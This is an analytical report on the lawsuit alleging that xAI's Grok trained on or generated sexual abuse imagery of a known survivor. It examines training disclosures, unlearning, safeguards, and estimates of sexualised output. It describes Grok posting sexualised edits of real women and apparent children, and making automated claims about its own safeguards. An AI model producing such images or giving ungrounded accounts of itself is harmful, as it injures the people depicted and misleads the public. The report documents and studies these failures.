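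The permission has exceptions. The Swiss data protection authority's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (FDPIC, 2025) confirms that users can object. According to Anonyome, X also agreed in September 2024 to stop using public posts that people in Europe had made between May and August that year. Neither exception gives Jane Doe 1 much protection, because the choice belongs to the person who posts a picture, not the person in it.

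xAI's description of its training data is better evidence than the terms. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the first version of its European disclosure, dates from 8 July and lists "social media images" among more than a billion training pictures. The August version specifies images from X and confirms that xAI also trained on people's exchanges with Grok and on synthetic images, which are pictures made by AI. Both versions appeared before Jane Doe 1 sued, so neither is a response to her lawsuit.

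However, the disclosure covers Grok 4.5 and its update, Grok 4.6, which SpacexAI describes as a "text-output model". It takes in pictures and produces words. Grok's image generator, Grok Imagine, is a different model, and xAI may have trained it on different data. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard lists similar summaries he found in July for image models from Adobe, Microsoft and Meta, but none for Grok Imagine. He notes that models released in Europe before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary does not necessarily break any rule.

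The weakest step concerns filtering. According to paragraph 59, as YAC News reports it, xAI gives violent content as an example of what it excludes and does not mention CSAM or any sexual content in its published practices. But violent content is only an example, so xAI may exclude other material too. In both European summaries, xAI says it uses filters, keyword rules and classifiers (programs that estimate what a file contains) to screen out "content that may be illegal", which plainly includes CSAM.

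The summaries still leave doubt about how well the screening works. Neither mentions hash matching, the standard way to find known CSAM. In the August version, SpacexAI says it consults the US government's list of piracy markets when excluding websites, but it names no list of known abuse material. The form requires only a general description, so xAI may use hash lists without saying so. Maynard points out that nobody has audited the figures in these summaries, and the same caution applies to xAI's account of its filters.

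Even if every premise is true, permission to train on public posts shows only that her images could have entered the training data. For one of them to have done so, it must have been public when xAI collected the data, xAI must have selected it, and the filters must have missed it. Some coverage skips these steps. Gizmodo writes that every piece of CSAM Grok posted went back into the chatbot automatically, but the passage it quotes from the complaint is conditional: "If such material entered training".

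A file with more public copies is more likely to enter the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting in. With 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one got in would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But this assumes that each copy passes or fails independently, which isn't true under a hash check, because a hash that matches one exact copy matches them all. How much the number of copies matters therefore depends mostly on whether xAI used hash lists, which is not public.

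### The alleged feedback loop

The complaint also describes how new images could enter Grok's training data. Grok makes a picture, its account posts it on X, and xAI's policy treats both the public post and the output as training material. A later version of Grok could then learn from images an earlier version made. Daily Journal calls this "potentially" a cycle, while Law360's summary lists it without qualification among the suit's claims.

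If a user uploaded an old picture of the survivor and Grok's edited version entered the training data for the next model, xAI would have trained on an image of her even if its original dataset held none. The AI-generated picture would also be harder to filter than an old recording, because its hash would not be on any list until someone had found and classified it.

xAI's own disclosures make part of this plausible, since it confirms training on user exchanges and synthetic images. But companies usually make synthetic data deliberately for a purpose, and SpacexAI gives safety and instruction-following as examples. That is different from sweeping up whatever Grok posts. The public record does not show that any abusive output completed the circuit. Timing limits the possibility too: a picture that Grok made in January 2026 could not have influenced the version of Grok that made it.

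### The precedent of LAION-5B

Known CSAM has entered AI training data before. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by a German non-profit organisation, is a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, which developers used to download the pictures. Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked part of it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He used a classifier to pick out entries likely to be unsafe and compared them with hashes of known material, so the researchers did not have to look at the pictures. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them with help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

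That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million. At the same rate, a billion unscreened web pictures would include about 550. Thiel's count was probably too low, because many links had died by the time he checked and he examined only part of the list. But a developer that screened its data well would have fewer.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups. Runway, an AI company, also took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on data from LAION-5B. But people had already downloaded that model many times, and cleaning the dataset did not change their copies.

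A smaller case is closer to Jane Doe 1's allegation. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre reported finding CSAM in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures used to build nudity detectors. More than 120 of the pictures showed victims investigators had already identified. Respectable researchers can therefore use a dataset for years without noticing that it contains images of known victims.

Other developers screen their training data for abuse material. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for AI training. Amazon used a deliberately broad hash check, which also produced false matches, and said it removed the suspected items before training. xAI's count of more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC might include reports of material found in training data, but no published breakdown shows whether it does.

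Nothing public connects xAI to LAION-5B. The European form asks for the names of large public datasets, but xAI gives only a general description. From August to December 2024, Grok's picture feature ran on FLUX.1, a model from Black Forest Labs, whose founders had helped to create Stable Diffusion. That connects some of the people but isn't evidence about the data. In the Tennessee teenagers' suit, Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM, but it does not allege this of xAI. The LAION-5B precedent shows that what Jane Doe 1 alleges can happen through carelessness, but not that it happened at xAI, or that xAI did it "knowingly", as one of her lawyers said in the press release that Gizmodo quotes.

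### Why deleting a file does not undo training

If her images were used in training, deleting the files now would not change the model. Similarly, if four people are 150, 160, 170 and 200 centimetres tall, their average height is 170, and crossing the tallest person off the list does not change the average already written down. That average can be corrected by multiplying 170 by four, subtracting 200 and dividing by three, which gives 160. An image model cannot be corrected this way, because each adjustment to its parameters depended on all the adjustments before it.

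*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, adds that training involves chance, which makes it hard to trace what any one item contributed. According to the report, a company needs good records of where its data came from before it can remove anything, but those records do not show how the data influenced the model. The passage of the complaint that YAC News quotes likewise describes complete removal as "technically difficult" and states that xAI has not publicly claimed to have done it.

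The only dependable remedy is to remove the files and train a new model from scratch. This guarantees that the files did not shape the new model, provided that the company found every copy and did not train on pictures made by the old model. A new version number does not mean that a company has retrained from scratch. SpacexAI built Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, so Grok 4.6 started with whatever was in Grok 4.5's parameters.

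Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers. If the data is in ten parts, removing one picture means retraining only one of the ten models. But the developer has to plan this before training starts, and there is no public sign that xAI did.

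Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing a particular picture, person or subject. They are much cheaper and can make an unwanted result rarer, but they don't prove that the influence is gone. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George et al., 2025) found that subjects such methods had apparently erased from image models could return after further training on unrelated pictures. A company that constantly updates its models would have to keep testing for this.

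*Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends a more modest practice for ordinary personal data, which is to leave the person's record out of every future training run. The article concedes that no regulator has tested this position. The practice is reasonable when someone wants an old address forgotten, but it is much harder to defend for records of a child's abuse, which the company never had a right to hold.

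Retraining would also not address the other two explanations. A model never trained on a picture of Jane Doe 1 could still edit one that a user supplied, or take her likeness from an ordinary photograph. Preventing that requires checks on uploads and outputs, or a model that cannot make sexual images of real people.

### Records that would settle the training question

Logs of individual requests could show whether a user supplied a picture, but checking whether the survivor's images were in the training data would require different records.

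| Record | What it could establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The list of files used to train each image model, with their hashes | Whether any file matches her catalogued series | xAI may not have kept it, and altered copies need a perceptual comparison |
| Collection records from X and from xAI's web crawler | When and where xAI obtained a matching file | Collecting a file does not prove training on it |
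| Filtering logs and the hash lists xAI used | Whether xAI looked for known CSAM and what it removed | A filter can miss files without leaving a record |
| Reports to NCMEC about training data | Whether xAI found such material, and when it knew | They cover only what xAI detected |
| Saved versions of the models | Whether a model responds to her images as it does to training pictures | The answer is a probability |

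The list of training files would be the best evidence. A match with the catalogue would prove that xAI had the file in its training set. If the list was complete and perceptual comparison found no match, her lawyers would have little support for the training claim, but they could still pursue their claim about the images Grok generated.

If the list no longer exists, experts could test the saved models without generating any pictures. They would measure how accurately a model predicts a known picture, then compare the result with those for similar pictures known to be absent from its training data. Unusually accurate predictions suggest that the model was trained on the picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that such tests could identify more than 80% of an autoregressive model's training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of other pictures. For the diffusion models they compared, the figure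 was about 6%. The tests would probably work less well on a model trained only once or twice on each of billions of pictures. Only people legally allowed to handle the series could run the tests on Jane Doe 1's images.

Public disclosure is unlikely to replace these records. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers, gave xAI no points for disclosing which user data it trains on. xAI is also challenging a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI objects to giving the public even this basic information, and its case was before an appeals court in July. If xAI loses, it will have to describe its sources and types of data but not list individual files, so Jane Doe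 1's lawyers would still need a court order to find out whether xAI trained on hers.

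## Altering real photographs and posting them to X

Jane Doe 1 also blames the way xAI built Grok, and this part of her case does not depend on what the training data contained. According to AFP, she alleges that xAI built Grok to make sexual pictures from photographs of real, recognisable people, and that the company then posted those pictures straight to X. In Hetzscholdt's more detailed account of the allegation, Grok could change a person's clothes or other parts of a picture while keeping the face recognisable, and its connection to X let people make and publish a picture in practically one step.

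Much of this is undisputed. Any useful photo editor keeps faces recognisable, because someone who asks for a different background still wants to look like themselves, and Grok's account did post edited pictures in public. The dispute is about the sexual content and the reason for it. According to Gizmodo, the complaint alleges that xAI meant Grok to answer requests for sexual content in order to "entice more users of both X and Grok". CyberScoop also reports the plaintiff's claim that competitors put up safeguards while xAI "did the opposite" and built Grok into X.

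There is good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to make sexual pictures of adults. The company advertised a "Spicy Mode" for making them. The complaint in the January suit, *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), quotes xAI's published instructions to the model, which set no restrictions on "adult sexual content" unless another instruction did. But the same complaint acknowledges that xAI told Grok not to create CSAM, even of fictional children. According to Hetzscholdt, Jane Doe 1 argues in her complaint that this protection is too weak, partly because xAI also told Grok that certain words for young people do not necessarily mean minors. The evidence better supports the view that xAI accepted a risk to children than the view that it wanted sexual pictures of them.

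### From a request to a public reply

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her garden on X. A stranger replies, tags @grok and asks for snow on the lawn. X passes both the photograph and the request to Grok, where xAI's model generates a new picture. Grok's account then posts the picture as a public reply beneath the original. The woman did not ask for the edit and cannot stop it before other people see it. The stranger also doesn't see the picture until it is public.

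A private tool can alter a photograph in the same way, but it returns the picture only to the person who asked, who then decides whether to publish it. This can still do serious harm. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a plaintiff in the January suit, South Carolina Roe, who alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the foundation, a British group that works against online abuse images, found such material on a dark web forum. The evidence that Grok made the material comes from claims by the forum's users.

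Public replies also show everyone who reads them that the request worked, so others can try the same thing. In a suit filed on 18 November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, alleges that several accounts replied to a photograph she had posted and asked Grok for sexual pictures of her. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) quotes her complaint, which says Grok responded "by posting the requested images". She also alleges that X hid the pictures from her when she reported them but left them visible to everyone else. Unlike Jane Doe 1, she has sued X Corp. as well as xAI.

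For Grok's account to edit one of the old images of Jane Doe 1 in a public reply, someone would first have had to post that image on X, where the network's checks for known CSAM could have caught it. A file uploaded to Grok's separate app or website would have gone straight to xAI. The published accounts of her complaint do not identify which route anyone used.

### How Grok gained these features

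Grok could not handle pictures when xAI launched it in November 2023. The March complaint, *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), describes the early versions, and the January complaint covers most of what followed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | xAI launches Grok as a text-only chatbot |
| August 2024 | Paying X subscribers can generate pictures with Grok |
| December 2024 | Users can tag Grok's account on X, and xAI releases its own image model, Aurora |
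| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, its picture and video tool, with Spicy Mode |
| 24 December 2025 | All X users can ask Grok for pictures |
| 29 December 2025 | X adds a one-click editing feature |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits picture requests to paying subscribers |
| 14 January 2026 | X announces that Grok will stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing |

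The sources disagree about some of these dates. The January complaint says subscribers began tagging Grok for pictures in August 2024, but it also says Grok joined X as an account in December 2024. KQED dates both events to December, so the August feature was probably a picture tool inside Grok's own chat window. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, dates the subscriber limit to 9 January, perhaps because of the time difference.

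Spicy Mode and the public replies were separate features, although news reports often mention them together. Spicy Mode was part of Grok Imagine, and xAI advertised it as a benefit of subscriptions starting at $30 a month. According to the January complaint, a senior employee wrote on 24 July 2025, eleven days before the launch, that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. When someone asked whether xAI did safety at all, the employee replied "working on it". These posts suggest the safety team was short of staff, but they do not show which checks it had already built.

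The surge in sexual pictures on X began on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had altered, according to The Decoder. X first responded by requiring people to pay. Grok's account began answering requests with a message that picture generation was for subscribers and a link to subscribe. The January complaint argues that this turned the abuse into a source of income and that requests "did not slow down".

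The complaint cites an estimate that Grok was making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on 9 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports an earlier estimate of up to 6,700 an hour. The researchers may have counted differently, but a fall of that size suggests that the limit greatly reduced the number of pictures without stopping them. The limit applied only to X. Futurism (2026), citing Wired, reported that the web version of Grok still made sexual pictures of real people for free.

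Accounts differ on where the change of 14 January applied. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X imposed a worldwide block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked wholly generated pictures of that kind only where they were illegal. The January complaint, filed nine days later, alleges that the change covered some places but had no effect in the United States. X may have announced a worldwide rule and failed to enforce it, or the plaintiff's lawyers may have mistaken the narrower rule for the whole policy.

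### Tests of the restrictions

Later reports found gaps in the restrictions. In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) described research in which people could still use Grok to make fake nudes. The same week, IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Its headline finding is about pictures that remained available, which shows poor removal but not necessarily that Grok was still making new ones.

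The Canadian Centre for Child Protection published its findings in September, and The New York Times investigated at the same time. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reports that the Centre found Grok still generating banned content. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian article about the same investigations, reports instead that X had curbed Grok but still could not control what its users posted.

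Both accounts could be right, since a tool can produce far less banned material than before and still produce some. The missing figure is the share of banned requests that Grok fulfilled before and after each change. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether these tests found rare failures or common ones. Gizmodo reported that Spicy Mode was still available in late August, with more restrictions. CyberScoop reports that Musk sued Minnesota's attorney general in July over a state law that bans such tools and imposes fines of $500,000 for sexually explicit AI alterations. He argues that the law violates the First Amendment.

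### The estimate of three million images

The best-known figures for the surge are in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.62 million pictures that Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of the sample to be sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children.

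The group estimated the totals by scaling up its sample, in which each picture represented about 231 of the 4.62 million posted. The 12,995 sexualised pictures in the sample gave an estimate of about three million, or 190 a minute over the eleven days. The 101 pictures that appeared to show children, 0.505% of the sample, gave an estimate of 23,338, or one every 41 seconds.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. For a share of 0.505% in a sample of 20,000, the standard error is √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.05 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 18,800 to 27,900 pictures. Hetzscholdt, citing the group's published method, gives a wider interval of 17,099 to 30,039, presumably because it also allows for mistakes in sorting the pictures.

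Judging age is the harder problem, because reviewers had only the picture to go by and adults can look young, particularly in a picture that an AI model has altered. If 20 of the 101 people were really adults, the estimate would fall to about 18,700. Mistaking children for adults would change the estimate more, because the sample contained so many sexualised pictures that reviewers took to show adults. If 1% of those really showed children, the estimate would rise to about 53,000. The figure of 23,338 is therefore much less precise than it looks, though only a very large error would bring it close to zero.

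The study also counted pictures that nobody had complained about. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the group did not establish how many were made without consent. Some people, including Musk, edited pictures of themselves. That uncertainty about consent does not apply to pictures of children, because a child cannot consent to a sexual image.

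The Center for Countering Digital Hate is not a neutral observer. Musk has sued it, and its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called Grok a "child-porn generator" when he discussed the findings in Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*. But other counts also found sexualised pictures in very large numbers:

- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.
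- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 of Grok's pictures from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.
- The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot (2026).

The percentages vary because the researchers counted different things on different days. Bouchaud's report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published by the non-profit AI Forensics, also found that 2% of the pictures showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A Google AI model judged the ages. The figure is four times the Center's 0.5%, but it includes pictures that were not sexualised and 18-year-olds, who are legally adults.

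X was slow to remove the pictures. On 15 January, a week after the study period, 29 of the 101 sampled pictures of apparent children were still publicly accessible. At that rate, about 6,700 of the estimated total would still have been accessible. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that picture files could stay online even after X removed the posts containing them.

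### The safeguards that xAI allegedly lacked

Jane Doe 1's complaint alleges that xAI ignored standard ways of preventing abuse material, according to the Irish Examiner. The complaint calls Grok's safeguards "very weak" because they relied on detecting "clear intent" in the wording of a request, CyberScoop reports. If a filter that examines only the wording misjudges a request, nothing prevents a model that can make sexual pictures from making one.

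No press account gives the complaint's full list of missing safeguards. The January and March suits, against the same two companies, are more specific about which safeguards are allegedly standard in the industry. (The March suit also has a plaintiff called Jane Doe 1, who is a different person.) The table applies the main safeguards from these cases to the three ways Grok could have produced a new image of the survivor.

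| Safeguard | A user supplies a known abuse image | A user supplies an ordinary photograph of her | The model memorised images of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking uploads against hash lists | Should catch an unaltered copy | Finds no match | Has no upload to check |
| Refusing sexual edits of real people | Should block the request | Should block the request | May not apply, because nobody supplies a photograph |
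| Screening outputs | Could block the result | Could block the result | Could block the result |
| Filtering training data | Does not prevent the edit, but may make the model worse at it | Same effect | Prevents it if the filter catches the copies |

A hash check at upload is the cheapest of these safeguards and fits her case best, because her images have long been on hash lists. If a user gave Grok an identical copy of one of those images and xAI ran no check, the failure would be easy to explain to a jury. xAI would have an easier defense if it had run a check that missed an altered file.

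The March complaint overstates what hash matching can do. It describes the method as a way to block "similar, newly generated content", but a wholly new picture of a known victim usually has no close match on any hash list. A perceptual hash check on Grok's outputs could still catch a lightly edited version of a known image, or a near copy of one that the model had memorised.

An output classifier estimates whether the finished picture is sexual and whether it shows a child, regardless of how the model made it. It is the only safeguard in the table that could work in all three cases. It will sometimes be wrong, so the company has to decide how many harmless pictures to block in order to stop more harmful ones. On X, the check would have to finish before Grok's account posted the reply. The January complaint alleges that xAI either had no such classifier or did not use it effectively.

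Filtering the training data matters less than the plaintiffs in the January suit suggest. Their complaint alleges that xAI did not filter its data to the industry standard, and that "the deepfakes would never have been created" if it had. OpenAI and Google remove sexual and abusive pictures from their training data, which makes their models worse at producing them. But swimwear appears in ordinary holiday photographs and shopping catalogues, so a model trained on well-filtered data could still have put a real person in a swimsuit. In Jane Doe 1's case, filtering would matter most if Grok had memorised her images.

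Refusing sexual edits of real people would have the broadest effect on the pictures that appeared in January. The March complaint overstates the problem when it argues that no developer can prevent a model that makes sexualised images of adults from making CSAM, since output screening would stop some of it. But a company that allows sexual pictures of adults has to judge the age of the person in every one, which is hard. If it refused all sexual edits of real people, it would only have to recognise that the photograph shows a real person and that the request or the result is sexual. The drawback is that consenting adults could not make such pictures of themselves.

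According to AFP, Jane Doe 1's complaint contrasts xAI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which block most requests for sexual images. The comparison shows that stricter rules were commercially possible, but not how often the other companies' tools fail. The complaints, as reported, include no side-by-side test.

xAI has not published a list of the checks that it ran on uploads and outputs before January. Its reports to NCMEC suggest that it detects some illegal material, but not at what stage. The dates matter too, because a safeguard that xAI added in February would not have stopped a picture that Grok made in January.

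### What Musk and xAI have said

Musk gave his best-known answer on 14 January, the day X announced the ban on revealing edits. *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI* (Datta, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He added that Grok makes pictures "only according to user requests" and that "it will refuse to produce anything illegal".

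Musk's denial covered only naked images, and only what he knew. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok usually refused requests for nudity but agreed to put people in revealing clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate covers all sexualised pictures, so it and Musk's statement could both be true of the public replies on X. But a picture does not have to show nudity to count as CSAM under US law, and the Internet Watch Foundation had announced a week earlier that the forum images included partly naked girls.

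xAI's later suits against users undermine his claim that Grok refuses illegal requests. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) also reported that a post from Grok's account in early January acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". That post is weaker evidence than it appears, because Grok generates its posts automatically and has no reliable information about what xAI's engineers have found. News outlets and the plaintiff's lawyers have treated it as an admission, but it is not the same as a statement by a company executive.

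The claim that Grok acts only on requests is mostly accurate for X, where somebody had to tag the account. But people who request a picture are not always requesting a sexual one. The January complaint cites a reporter who tried Spicy Mode in August 2025, chose the singer Taylor Swift as the subject, and received partly nude videos of her without asking for nudity. Nobody has published a similar example involving a child.

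X has blamed users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson told reporters in January that anyone who got Grok to produce illegal material would face "the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that xAI answered journalists' questions about the January suit with an automated email containing the words "Legacy Media Lies". Neither reply addresses whether xAI checked uploads for known abuse images.

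### Whether Grok's account posted images of Jane Doe 1

No public evidence shows that Grok's own account posted an image of Jane Doe 1. The Guardian reported that the Canadian Centre found AI-generated CSAM of her on X, but did not name the account that posted it. AFP's summary says that xAI itself posted the pictures, but it describes how Grok allegedly worked in general, not her case specifically.

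The Center for Countering Digital Hate's study cannot fill this gap. Nobody has reported comparing its sample with known series of abuse images, and the sample contained only about one in 231 of the pictures Grok posted. If Grok's account had posted ten pictures of Jane Doe 1 in those eleven days, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one.

A public reply from Grok would be much easier to trace than a picture from the app, because it would show the date and Grok's account name and appear beneath the request that prompted it. X may have kept those details even if it has deleted the post. X Corp. is not a defendant in Jane Doe 1's case, so her lawyers might have to subpoena the company to get them.

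## How new images harm a survivor again

The abuse of Jane Doe 1 ended long before xAI existed, and strangers had been trading the recordings for about 20 years before Grok could edit a picture. If xAI asks what further harm it could have done, the answer requires separating four injuries: the abuse itself, the circulation of the recordings, the knowledge that strangers keep viewing them, and the creation of scenes that never happened.

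The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and YAC News, says something about each.

| Injury | Who caused it | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The abuse | An adult man | Repeated abuse over several years, recorded for distribution |
| Circulation of the recordings | Everyone who copied, traded or hosted them | "Hundreds of thousands of files" in police submissions to NCMEC, and copies found "on xAI" |
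| Knowledge that strangers view them | The same people | "Countless notifications" since the early 2000s |
| Invented scenes | Allegedly xAI, and perhaps users who asked for them | New images, each "a new personal injury" |

Images that circulate without a survivor's knowledge can still hurt her, for example if a stranger recognises her and begins to follow her. Knowing that they are circulating can also hurt her, even if nobody who has the files comes near her.

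The complaint alleges a new "personal injury" because Masha's Law allows a victim to sue only if she suffered one. According to the passage that YAC News quotes, she is injured each time Grok creates an image. By that reasoning, an image that only one user ever saw would still have injured her. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention any psychological evidence about the new images, when she learned of them, or whether she has seen any.

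### Twenty years of notices

Most crime survivors can hope that the authorities will eventually stop writing to them about the crime, but the FBI still sends notices to Jane Doe 1 because other people keep committing new crimes with the same recordings. She could opt out, but then she might not hear of cases in which she could ask for restitution.

AI-generated images make the notices less informative. The survivor might get no notice about a new picture, because it is not in her catalogued series until an analyst recognises her in it. If she did get one, she might not be able to tell from it whether the defendant had an old recording or an AI-generated image of an invented scene.

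### What survivors report about recordings

Much of the evidence on how recordings affect survivors comes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which allegedly identified the new images of Jane Doe 1. Its *Survivors’ Survey Executive Summary* (2017) covers 150 adults who said that their childhood abuse was recorded and that the recordings were, or might have been, distributed online. They answered an online questionnaire, mostly in their own words, between January 2016 and July 2017.

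The Centre asked survivors how the images had affected them differently from the physical abuse, and 78 answered. About two-thirds mentioned that the images are permanent or that their distribution never ends. Powerlessness came up in 35% of the answers, shame and humiliation in 26%, and a feeling of being abused over and over in 22%. For 17%, the difference was that the physical abuse had stopped, or the abuser was no longer a threat, while the distribution continued.

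Of 103 respondents, 69% worried that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. Thirty people said this had already happened. Of 28 people who answered a question about being targeted by someone who had seen the images, 23 said they had been. Most of the 21 who gave details reported assault, stalking or sexual propositions, and 43% reported blackmail or threats.

These percentages would be a poor guide to survivors in general. The Centre found many of the participants through support networks, which is partly why 48% had lived in the Netherlands when the abuse happened. About half described abuse by several people working together, so the sample probably contains unusually severe cases. The Centre could not verify most of the answers. It also recommended its own web-searching system in the same document, which gave it an interest in showing that circulation does harm.

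The main question also asked how images hurt "differently", which encourages people to name a difference. Only eight respondents said that there was none or that the physical abuse had affected them more. In *The complex experience of child pornography survivors* (2018), a peer-reviewed study of 133 adults, nearly half said that the making of sexual images had caused specific problems, different from those caused by the rest of the abuse. That is only about half the share who reported a separate injury in the Centre's survey. The 2018 study also surveyed volunteers online, so it shares some of the Centre's limitations. Together, the two surveys are good evidence that many survivors experience the images as a separate injury and that many others do not.

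In the 2018 study, nearly half of respondents also worried all the time that people would recognise them or think they had taken part willingly. That fear is relevant to invented scenes. A third refused to talk about the images and 22% denied that any existed, so a survivor's silence about images is weak evidence that they do her no harm.

In the Canadian Centre's survey, 83% of 120 people said that their therapist knew about the images, but more than half of the 93 who answered a further question said that therapy had not dealt with the images' effects. Anyone calculating a survivor's losses from past therapy bills could therefore miss much of the harm the images caused her.

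More than 400 survivors had answered the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's surveys by September 2024, according to its *Survivors’ Survey* page. The Centre's *New report shares survivor experiences with tech companies’ failures* describes lifelong harms that companies often made worse by ignoring complaints. One survivor wrote that victims "shouldn’t have to spend 2+ hours every single day" searching for their own abuse so that companies will remove it.

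The 2017 and 2018 surveys concern recordings of real events and were completed years before the public could easily make realistic pictures with AI. Lawyers or campaigners who cite them in a case about AI are applying the findings to a different kind of image. This is reasonable for some harms. A survivor's fear that a stranger will recognise her depends on what the stranger has seen, and a convincing fake could be enough. The findings are less well supported as evidence of harms that depend on the picture showing something that happened, such as the shame some survivors feel about what an abuser made them do.

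### What invented scenes add

After the abuse of Jane Doe 1 stopped, people could still copy and trade the existing recordings, but they could not record more. With an image generator, people can put a survivor's likeness into new scenes. The respondents who complained of permanence were describing material that would never go away. A survivor whose likeness can be used this way also has to live with the possibility that there will be more of it.

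Invented scenes could also suggest worse things about her than recordings of what happened, because their maker can show anything, including a willingness that never existed. Nearly half of the people in the 2018 study already feared seeming willing, and such an image would confirm that fear. She could truthfully reply that the scene was invented, but to be believed she might have to describe the real abuse.

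New images are also harder to remove, because a substantially new picture is not on any hash list until someone finds and classifies it. The survivor who spent hours a day searching for known images would have more images to look for and less help finding them.

xAI's lawyers could answer that Jane Doe 1 lost less than someone who had never appeared in such material. In the Tennessee teenagers' suit, the complaint says that a child's features "will now forever be attached" to a video of her own abuse, as Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* quotes it. For those teenagers, the AI images created that association. For Jane Doe 1 it had existed for two decades. Some survivors might also find a fake less painful than a recording, because it shows something they did not go through. No study appears to have asked survivors of recorded abuse to compare the two.

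### AI images of known victims

Offenders had begun making AI images of known victims before Grok could generate pictures. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, the British group that later found forum users crediting Grok, reported that offenders were using AI to make new images of children whose abuse others had recorded years before. The foundation also counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark web forum over a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law.

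In July 2024 the foundation described a web page linking to AI models that people had adapted to depict 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The page is the clearest public evidence that offenders set out to make more material of particular survivors. It does not show how common the practice is, because the foundation studied places where such offenders gather.

The finding makes it more believable that someone would want new images of Jane Doe 1, whose series is "extremely well known" to the authorities, according to the Irish Examiner. It also gives xAI an alternative explanation, because the people in the foundation's reports mostly used software they could download and run on their own computers. An AI-generated image of a known victim therefore need not have come from Grok. Such an image would injure her about as much whichever program made it, but xAI would have caused the injury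 only if the program was Grok.

New images can also circulate. Lieff Cabraser alleges that the man who made AI images of the Tennessee teenagers traded them on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega for sexual material of other children. If a fabricated image of Jane Doe 1 were traded this way, strangers would copy and view it for years, adding to the harm she already suffers from the circulation of the old recordings.

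### People who appear only in AI images

People who appear in AI-made sexual images, but were never recorded being abused, are the closest available test of what an invented scene does by itself. Recent studies give better information about how many of these people there are than about how the images affected them. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About 6% said that someone had made a fake nude of them, but that is only about 70 people, too few for firm conclusions about different kinds of harm. In February 2026 UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had said that someone turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the previous year, but this figure does not measure the effect on the children.

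The mother of one Tennessee plaintiff suing xAI described her daughter having a panic attack over the images, according to the law firm Lieff Cabraser. In July the firm added another plaintiff, Jane Doe 5. A classmate's relative allegedly made abuse images from a graduation photograph taken when the girl was 14. In a statement the firm published, her mother said she feels "a complete lack of control over who has seen these images".

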